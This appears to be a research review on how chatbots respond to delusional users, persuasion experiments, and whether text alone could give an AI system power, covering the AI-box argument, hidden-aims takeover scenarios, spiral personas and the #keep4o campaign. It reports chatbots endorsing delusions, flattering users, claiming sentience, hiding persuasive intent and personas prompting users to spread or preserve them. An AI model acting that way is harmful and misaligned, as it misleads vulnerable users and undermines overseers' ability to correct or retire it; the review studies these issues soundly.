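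According to its public data description, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025) tested all 158 messages on three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025: GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5, and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When the two ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the more favorable one.

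All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages, but published accounts differ on how much. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the free version and nine times as high for GPT-5. Jutla told Dolan that the figures were about 26 and eight (*ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, 2026).

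The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because these are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If, for illustration, 5% of the control messages got a reply that was less than fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of the psychotic messages did, and a ratio of 43 would mean 69%. The free version did badly on either figure. On the same assumption, the paid version of GPT-5 would have failed on roughly 30%. The phrase "26 times more likely" in Dolan's headline is wrong if failures are common. In this example, a ratio of 26 means that replies to psychotic messages fail about 12 times as often.

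In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganized messages got inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones. Grandiosity may be harder for a chatbot to handle because a user's wild claim about their own discovery looks much like an ordinary request for encouragement.

Jutla told Dolan that the team found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With only 79 psychotic messages per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested one message and one reply at a time, so it could not detect differences that appear later in a conversation.

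### Twenty turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Such differences did appear in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026). Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange ideas. It started conversations from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic experiences and pseudoscience, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages by hand between Kimi K2 and the ChatGPT website. The team also ran every conversation through the API, which lets other software query a model directly. Most researchers use the API because it is quicker, but almost no ordinary users do.

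Two research assistants scored each of ChatGPT's replies for eight behaviors, counting a mild instance as 1 and a strong one as 3. A reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average score per reply for some of the behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, website | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four harmful behaviors | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
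| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

On the website, GPT-5's total for harmful behavior was less than a third of GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 still flattered users more than it pushed back. Kirgis and colleagues describe its sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, but the true number must be lower because the scoring counts a strong instance three times.

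GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. That could explain why Shen's team, which tested only opening messages, found no difference. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's kept rising until near the end, when a user who is getting worse needs them more.

The test dates could also explain the conflict. Kirgis and colleagues tested the API in early October 2025 and compared their results with a test from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October it showed much more helpful behavior than harmful behavior, although the model's name had not changed. Shen's team tested in late August, so it may have used a more harmful version of GPT-5. Any result about a named model may be out of date within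 weeks.

The scores are rough. The correlation between the two assistants' ratings of individual replies was only 0.41, and for harmful advice it was 0.09, which is close to no agreement. The main differences between models are large enough to show despite this, and they remained when the team used either assistant's scores alone or had GPT-5 grade the replies.

In one conversation, GPT-5 urged the simulated user to get help until the user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently without any break in the chat, and GPT-5 went along with the story. The referrals were good behavior, and its graders would have counted them as such. But GPT-5 could not check whether there was an ambulance, just as Gemini could not check whether there was a truck near Miami airport.

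### Real conversations, newer models

A simulated user may not write like someone who is losing touch with reality. *DelusionEval*, the replay test by Moore and colleagues, avoided this problem by using 589 excerpts from real conversations, most of them about 20 messages long. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored each new reply. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation.

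| Share of replies that | Original logs | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Expressed romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Discouraged self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
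| Discouraged violence | 19.1% | 7.2% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

The researchers picked excerpts in which the original replies endorsed delusions, so almost any new set of replies would do so less often. Every model tested did, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals and endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. It is therefore fairer to compare the newer models with GPT-4o's second set of replies. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did in that set, Claude Opus 4.7 considerably less often, Gemini 3.1 Pro only slightly less often, and Grok 4.20 much more often.

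The low figures for discouraging violence need some care because each excerpt contains many messages, some of which probably don't mention violence. A score of 16% therefore does not mean that Claude let 84% of threats pass, but it is still far below GPT-5.4's score on the same excerpts. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.4 and may have favored its style, although that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

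Newer models did not always produce less delusional content. On a combined measure of such content, GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 32%, its successor GPT-4o scored about 50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 16%. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones, and extra reasoning before the reply made little measurable difference. One large Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story. This resembles Google's defense that Gemini's conversations with Gavalas were role-play.

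A model that scores low on sycophancy can still be unsafe. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the test and also the worst at discouraging harm.

### How soon a chatbot notices

Other tests have followed an invented user through a longer decline. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user begins with stress, poor sleep and mildly odd experiences, and ends in psychosis, with a delusion that includes the chatbot. Four trained psychology students rated when each model began to treat the conversation as a mental health problem.

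Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 by day 6. GPT-5.1 took until day 7 or 14, depending on the version, GPT-4o until day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro until day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all older models, never did. Sonnet went from never noticing in version 4 to noticing within a week in the next version, 4.5, so developers can evidently change this behavior quickly.

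Models that recognized the crisis did not always give the same advice. The Claude 4.5 models told the user to step back from the chatbot on at least 23 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 never did, even after it recognized the crisis, and offered itself as a source of comfort. Sterna and colleagues also criticize Haiku for raising the alarm too soon. They may be right, but every model got the same script, so the study can't show how often Haiku would raise the alarm with someone who was only tired and anxious.

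*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same escalating conversation about living in a simulation, at three different lengths. 404 Media reported that the longest version ran to 116 turns, and that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the highest risk, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed less. In this study people rated the replies to an invented user, whereas *DelusionEval* used a model to rate replies to real users. The two studies produced similar rankings despite these different methods, so the differences between companies are probably real.

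Newer models may also have improved less than these rankings suggest. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) reports small experiments with recent models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. The models correctly criticized delusional claims presented on their own, but affirmed the same claims in the middle of a conversation. When instructed to be honest, they disagreed explicitly, but the disagreement faded within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement outweighs the correction because that agreement remains in the text from which the model predicts its next reply. This explanation is untested, but it would explain why Gemini returned to the same story after its reminders to Gavalas.

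It would also mean that the sycophancy rate rises as the conversation goes on, whereas Chandra and colleagues assume it is fixed. *DelusionEval* reports a similar pattern: another 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of delusional content in the earlier replies.

None of these tests can show how a better reply would have helped the person reading it. In the replays, the user's next message was already written, and Sterna's user followed a script whatever the chatbot said. Kimi K2 did respond to the replies, but it had been told to be trusting and willing to be led. Real users are harder to predict. A blunt answer ended Brooks's belief but made little difference to Chail's.

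## Experiments on whether talking to a chatbot changes what people do

Unlike court files, medical notes and tests of chatbots' replies, a randomized trial can show how a conversation affects what people do. Researchers randomly assign some people to a conversation meant to influence them and others to something else, such as a chat about recycling. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the second group's behavior gives an estimate of what the first group would have done without that conversation.

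The results depend on what the researchers measure. The easiest method is to ask people whether their opinions have changed. Asking what they intend to do comes closer to measuring behavior, but people often don't do what they intend. The best evidence is an act the researchers can observe, such as a signature or a payment.

### Opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterward, people who had talked to the leading models agreed with the position 9 to 12 points more than a control group did, on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message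 the model had written, and about two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. When the newest version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true.

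This could help explain Brooks's belief, since ChatGPT sent him far more technical claims than he could check. It does not fit Chail's case, where the chatbot's replies were short and contained almost no information.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that language models were more persuasive than people, including champion debaters. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

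Conversation can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory, using evidence chosen for each person's version of it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued a warning about it in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and again show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own,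 according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, found that the effect persisted through most changes to how the conversation worked.

Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors cite a 2026 experiment by Costello's team in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

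### Intentions

The chatbots in these trials were meant to change people's minds, but in most of the cases in this report, the chatbot seems to have agreed with what the user already thought. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people who have quarreled with someone.

Researchers first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

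People who got the sycophantic replies were 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined conflicts, and 10% less willing in the real ones. In the real conflicts, they also rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The 10% figure is the better guide to ordinary life, and it amounts to about half a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot and had no group without one, so some of the difference may have come from the non-flattering chatbot making people more conciliatory, rather than from the flattering one making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues also write that brief interactions can shape "behavior", but they measured only intentions and didn't check whether anyone apologized.

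In a longer experiment, described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks. By the end, those with a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. That could remove a safeguard, because friends and relatives can notice when something is wrong. But the participants reported these changes themselves, and becoming less satisfied with one's social life is much less drastic than leaving one's family.

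### Following advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

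The chatbot also gave advice in the control group's conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. The gap of 16 percentage points suggests that people are more likely to follow advice about a personal problem than about a hobby. The gap does not show how many people did something they would not have done anyway. Some may already have been planning to see a doctor or apply for a new job when the chatbot advised it. But people followed surprising advice more often than predictable advice, which suggests that the chatbot was not just recommending what they already planned to do.

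Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the rate did not differ reliably between high-stakes and low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the stakes. That may be too harsh, because good advice about a serious problem is worth following, and almost all the advice in this trial was safe. People also seem to judge some of what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it gave poor reasons.

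The advice didn't make people feel better in the long run. Right after the conversation, the people who got it felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. By the follow-up, the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.

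### Signatures, donations and purchases

Luettgau's team had to rely on people's own reports of what they had done. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instead counted signatures on real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig farming. The models tried to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

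After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were more likely than the control group to sign the petition, by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 points in the second. Opinions moved much less. In the second trial, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not. Someone who already agrees can therefore be moved to act without much change of opinion. This is relevant to the cases in which the chatbot mainly reinforced what a user already believed, because such a user may need only encouragement to act. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and people who already agree with it have little reason to refuse.

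Of the eight strategies tested in the second trial, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies produced the most (23.7 points). The paper describes the effects on opinions and acts as uncorrelated, but eight strategies are too few to establish that. The measured correlation was 0.18, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

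Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result for charitable donations. Their study comparing models with debaters also included a trial comparing AI with professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

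About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. This is reassuring about lasting influence, but less so about acts that cannot be undone. Someone persuaded for only a few minutes can still send money, and the charity keeps it even if the donor later loses interest.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers picked a free e-book from a large catalog. A random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Labeling the titles as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could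 be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share was 40.7%, and fewer than 15% of people noticed any bias.

Participants could then swap the book for one dollar, and about two-thirds did, whether or not the chatbot had steered them. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people chose, but most of them valued the book at less than a dollar, and a choice that someone hardly cares about is easy to change.

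The evidence is more mixed where the choice concerned investments or health. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and others to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead. The instructed version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the other version in 8.8%. The instructed version was still no better at getting people to do any of the acts measured, so a chatbot may not need to manipulate people openly to influence what they do.

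The table compares the effects on opinions and acts in each study that measured both.

| Study | Effect on opinions | Effect on acts |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions, second trial (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Support up 0.15 standard deviations | 19.7 points more people signed |
| Models and fundraisers (Hackenburg and colleagues), separate trials | About 13 points on policy questions | 21 pence more of a £1 bonus donated |
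| Free e-books (Salvi and colleagues) | No more confidence that the book was a good fit | Sponsored titles chosen by 61.2%, against 22.4% with search; no clear difference in keeping the book over $1 |
| Public policy (Akbulut and colleagues) | More people strengthened or switched their views | More agreed to sign a petition; no clear difference in donations |
| Investments (Akbulut and colleagues) | More people strengthened or switched their views | More put their bonus into the investment; no clear difference in asking for an adviser |
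| Health supplements (Akbulut and colleagues) | More people switched preference, but only with the manipulative version | No clear difference in paying for a trial supply or asking for an adviser |

The health result is the closest to the medical cases, and the only one in which changed opinions did not clearly lead to acts. That is little reassurance, because the supplements were fictitious and participants had known about them for only a few minutes. Bowen Wan, by contrast, had taken her epilepsy drug for years and already wanted a lower dose.

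### Why the trials do not reproduce the cases

Most of the conversations in these trials lasted between 7 and 20 minutes, whereas Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted three weeks. In the formal model of delusional spirals, a user who starts undecided needs at least 12 rounds to become convinced of a falsehood, while conversations in the petition trials averaged fewer than five turns. The effect of one conversation fades within months, but it may not fade for someone who returns to the chatbot every day. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment is a partial exception to the short sessions, but its published results concern advice-seeking and satisfaction, not drastic acts.

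The trials also differ from the cases in ways that could make the chatbot look more powerful. The researchers paid participants to give a model their attention, whereas the companies did not pay users in the cases to talk to Gemini or ChatGPT. Most of the models in the trials also had explicit instructions to persuade, and no such aim is known in the cases. On the other hand, the participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, often about a subject someone else had chosen, while Gavalas was talking to what he thought was his wife.

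Ethics rules prevent experiments on the most serious acts. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm in an experiment, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts. In the advice trial, software checked every reply from GPT-4o and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore can't show how many people would follow dangerous medical advice of the kind that families blame for deaths, and neither could a larger trial under the same rules. The researchers also studied the general population rather than people in a crisis, who might respond very differently.

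Finally, averages can hide rare extreme reactions in a trial, just as they can in suicide rates. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and another 1,000 do not, and that everyone then rates their confidence in a dangerous belief from 0 to 100. The chatbot has no effect on 980 people but raises the confidence of the other 20 by 50 points. The average effect is

$$\frac{980 \times 0 + 20 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 1 \text{ point}$$

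A chatbot that moved everyone's rating by one point would produce the same average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 2.2 points either way, so the researchers would report no significant effect in either case.

Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of participants in every group had depression or anxiety scores that had risen past a clinical threshold by the follow-up. But only about one participant in nine was in the control group, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of one or two percentage points.

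Even with a perfect measure, a trial can miss a rare reaction because no participant has it. If one in 5,000 users developed a dangerous delusion in response to a chatbot, a trial in which 1,000 people used it would have an 82% chance of including nobody with that reaction. At the same rate, 160,000 of 800 million users would have it.

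## Whether the cases show that text alone can give an AI system power

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one chooses, even when others try to prevent them. If one user in 5,000 developed a dangerous delusion, many people would suffer, but no chatbot would gain that ability. Long before ChatGPT, some writers argued that a sufficiently capable AI system could gain it through text alone. Two of the best known of these writers now cite chatbot delusions in their warnings.

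### The any-output argument

The argument began as an objection to a safety measure in which an AI system that might be dangerous is kept in a "box", a sealed computer with no robot arm or network connection, only a screen on which its makers read what it writes. The makers have hands, passwords and bank accounts, and they built the system in order to act on its answers. If the system understood them well enough, its writing could get them to do what it could not do itself. Restricting its output reduces this risk only up to a point, because the system is useless if nobody reads what it writes.

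Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2002, he wrote that a mind faster and better than a human's could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When people replied that they could just say no, he offered them a test. He would play the AI in a private chat, the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and he would pay $10 if he had not persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out after at least two hours.

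Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote down, the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money, make real threats or win by a trick. But the gatekeeper had to keep talking for the full time and could not consult friends, and both players had to keep the conversation secret. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky describes winning the first trial. He also won the second, then won one and lost two of three later trials for larger sums. He calls the first two results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair because, without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether he found a good argument or wore the gatekeepers down.

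The rules also excluded an easier way to escape. A real system might provide the design for a useful machine that does something its builders don't expect, without the gatekeeper ever agreeing to release the system. The any-output argument therefore covers more than persuasion. The chatbot cases mostly involve persuasion, except those in which a user simply trusted bad medical advice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an advanced system might have, and explains that the system could use it to recruit human helpers, persuade gatekeepers and influence governments. In his version, the system also plans ahead and hides its real aims, behaving well while it is weak and revealing them only when people can no longer stop it.

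In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, *AI-Induced Psychosis* discusses the chatbot cases mainly as evidence about control rather than persuasion. ChatGPT could explain why flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is harmful, but it flattered such users anyway in long conversations, for months, while OpenAI tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man, John, who agrees that such flattery is dangerous but keeps flattering his vulnerable friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if all those friends would have become ill without him. They add that some users did not seem to be heading for a breakdown.

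Yudkowsky and Soares call the cases only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. They also concede that chatbots do not seem strategic, since a chatbot that influences a deluded hedge fund manager doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. But in an interview for *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025), Soares called Adam Raine's case "the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic with smarter systems.

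Later evidence can hardly count against the argument about control, because Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would reduce the problem with patches that left its source untouched. OpenAI's apparent success in the replay tests, where GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, is consistent with that prediction. The argument about persuasion is easier to test, because it depends on what people did after reading the text.

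### Users who worked for a persona

In most of the cases, nothing the user did could have benefited the chatbot. Gavalas went to Miami to fetch a body for Gemini, but there was no truck or robot. The closest known example of acts that did serve a chatbot is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay based on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts that Lopez read without AI help.

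The users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with a name and a personality, usually preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas. A few appeared in early 2025, and their number jumped at the start of April. Lopez therefore thinks GPT-4o's 27 March update is a more likely cause than the update that made it flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew a month later.

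Many of these users then began to work for the persona. They published its manifestos, set up forums and websites, and campaigned for AI rights. They also circulated "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time, even on GPT-5. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing but text the chatbot had written.

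Lopez considers whether the personas are friends with wants of their own, parasites, or enemies preparing a takeover, and notes that these views can overlap. Lopez thinks unplanned parasitism is the most likely. If some personas happen to produce text that leads users to spread them, those personas will become more common without intending to, as a chain letter does.

The first commenter objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but left out what the users believed. On this view, someone who thinks they have found a suffering mind will naturally try to help it, which would be misguided altruism rather than infection. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christianity that covers the churches and the copying of Bibles but not what Christians believe.

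Another reader replied that the explanation could leave out beliefs, because personas that claim to be sentient will spread better whether or not the claim is true. The first commenter answered that this explanation already depends on psychology, since it assumes that people help whatever they believe to be sentient. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity moved many of the users, but thought the personas had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. Lopez also argued that something can still be a parasite when its host is happy to carry it.

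The commenter has the better explanation of why people did the work. But under either explanation, text led people to spend months producing and distributing more text like it, a kind of influence that the suicides and attacks do not show. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the parasite view predicts, which is the right way to test whether the word "parasite" adds anything to the description.

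The benefit to any AI system is doubtful, though. Copies of a prompt don't give a model money, computing power or influence over its own training. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of later models, which would be a real gain if it worked, but Lopez has no evidence that it did. Lopez also found few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a seed, which means the user was already looking for a persona before the chatbot replied.

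### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Lopez says GPT-4o "inspired" the campaign and warns that future models will know the tactic works.

GPT-4o could have caused the campaign in two ways. Its replies might have urged users to fight for it, which would be persuasion by an AI system. Or users might have grown fond of it and complained when the company took it away, which can happen without the product persuading anyone. In 1985, Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe within three months of replacing it because customers were furious. Chat logs from before the protest could help show which explanation is right, but the published studies of the campaign use public posts.

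Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote about losing "Solace", apparently the name of a companion. Others complained that they had paid for a choice of models. Posts about losing that choice were more likely to use the language of rights, and Lai concludes that removing it turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but both measures are based on talk about choice, though with separate word lists, so they would tend to correlate anyway.

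A much larger collection of posts shows a similar pattern. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gathered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted them by theme and by the reasons they gave. Of the 22,879 posts with an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could have two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

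These are reasons customers would give, but they do not rule out persuasion, because a person whose chatbot had asked for help might well write about trust and rights. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), who had cried all morning over a "friend of my heart" and asked to be able to choose the old model again, was upset enough to complain without being prompted.

Users may also defend a model for reasons that fall between persuasion and ordinary attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief and mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If training on approval has produced a model that people can't bear to lose, they can come to protect it without being asked. A chatbot, unlike Coca-Cola, can also tell its users that it loves them. Such attachment makes a flawed model harder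 to withdraw, as OpenAI found in August. But the users' loyalty was a side effect of how the company had trained the model, and the model had no way to direct it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers. If ChatGPT had 200 million daily users, 0.1% would be 200,000 people, about 30 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection.

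The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, above its August level, but OpenAI still went ahead with it. TechRadar's *I'm grieving* (2026) describes users mourning AI friends that OpenAI had "erased", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on users trying to recreate the model for themselves. They could draw on a version that OpenAI still offered to software developers.

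A louder campaign therefore achieved less. One would expect this if OpenAI had been weighing customers' unhappiness against the cost of keeping an old product, and had found a replacement that most of them accepted. The people who made the decision do not seem to have shared users' attachment to GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff known online as Roon had called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

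### From a grave act to power

To get from the cases to the conclusion that text alone can give a system power, one needs roughly these premises:

1. A chatbot's text can be enough to bring about a grave act.
2. A system can choose who will act.
3. It can steer that person toward a goal of its own.
4. It succeeds often enough to plan around.
5. The person carries out the act competently.
6. Nobody who could prevent the act finds out in time.
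7. Each success makes the next one easier.

The cases support the view that text can be enough to give an AI system power, where "enough" means only that the system contributed nothing besides words. Wongbandue very likely would not have set out for a stranger's address in New York without the messages inviting him there. His stroke and Gavalas's collapsing marriage probably mattered too, but no chatbot had caused them.

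None of the cases shows a chatbot choosing a person for what that person could do for it. The users came to the chatbots, mostly for recipes, spreadsheets or companionship. In Lopez's accounts, the best predictors of a spiral persona were characteristics of the user, such as heavy cannabis use, mental illness or an interest in mysticism. The predictors did not include access to anything that might be useful to an AI system.

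Chail's chatbot approved of his plan and also wrote the sentence that, by his account, made him give himself up. A system steering him toward a goal would not have done both. The spiral personas are better evidence of steering, because users with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes, and the chatbot often suggested moving the persona to another company's model.

Two readers argued about those themes in the comments on *Folie à Machine*, another essay on chatbots and belief. One pointed out that if chatbots were looking for each user's weak spot, the resulting beliefs would vary far more. The other replied that the details do vary, and that the deeper themes recur because the underlying models are so alike. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the models have a goal, since a built-in tendency would also produce the same themes everywhere. *Mind Viruses*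 (2026) offers some support for a built-in tendency. Its experiments bred messages that spread between AI models, and language about resonance, persistence and a coming unity kept appearing. But by then the models may have learned some of that language from the spiral posts.

Chatbots did not reliably lead people to grave acts, which were rare even among those who talked to them for weeks. In controlled trials, chatbots got noticeably more people to sign petitions and give away small sums, but these acts took almost no effort or money. Lopez reports that users had been breaking free of chatbot personas almost from the start, most often because the chatbot told a lie too blatant to believe.

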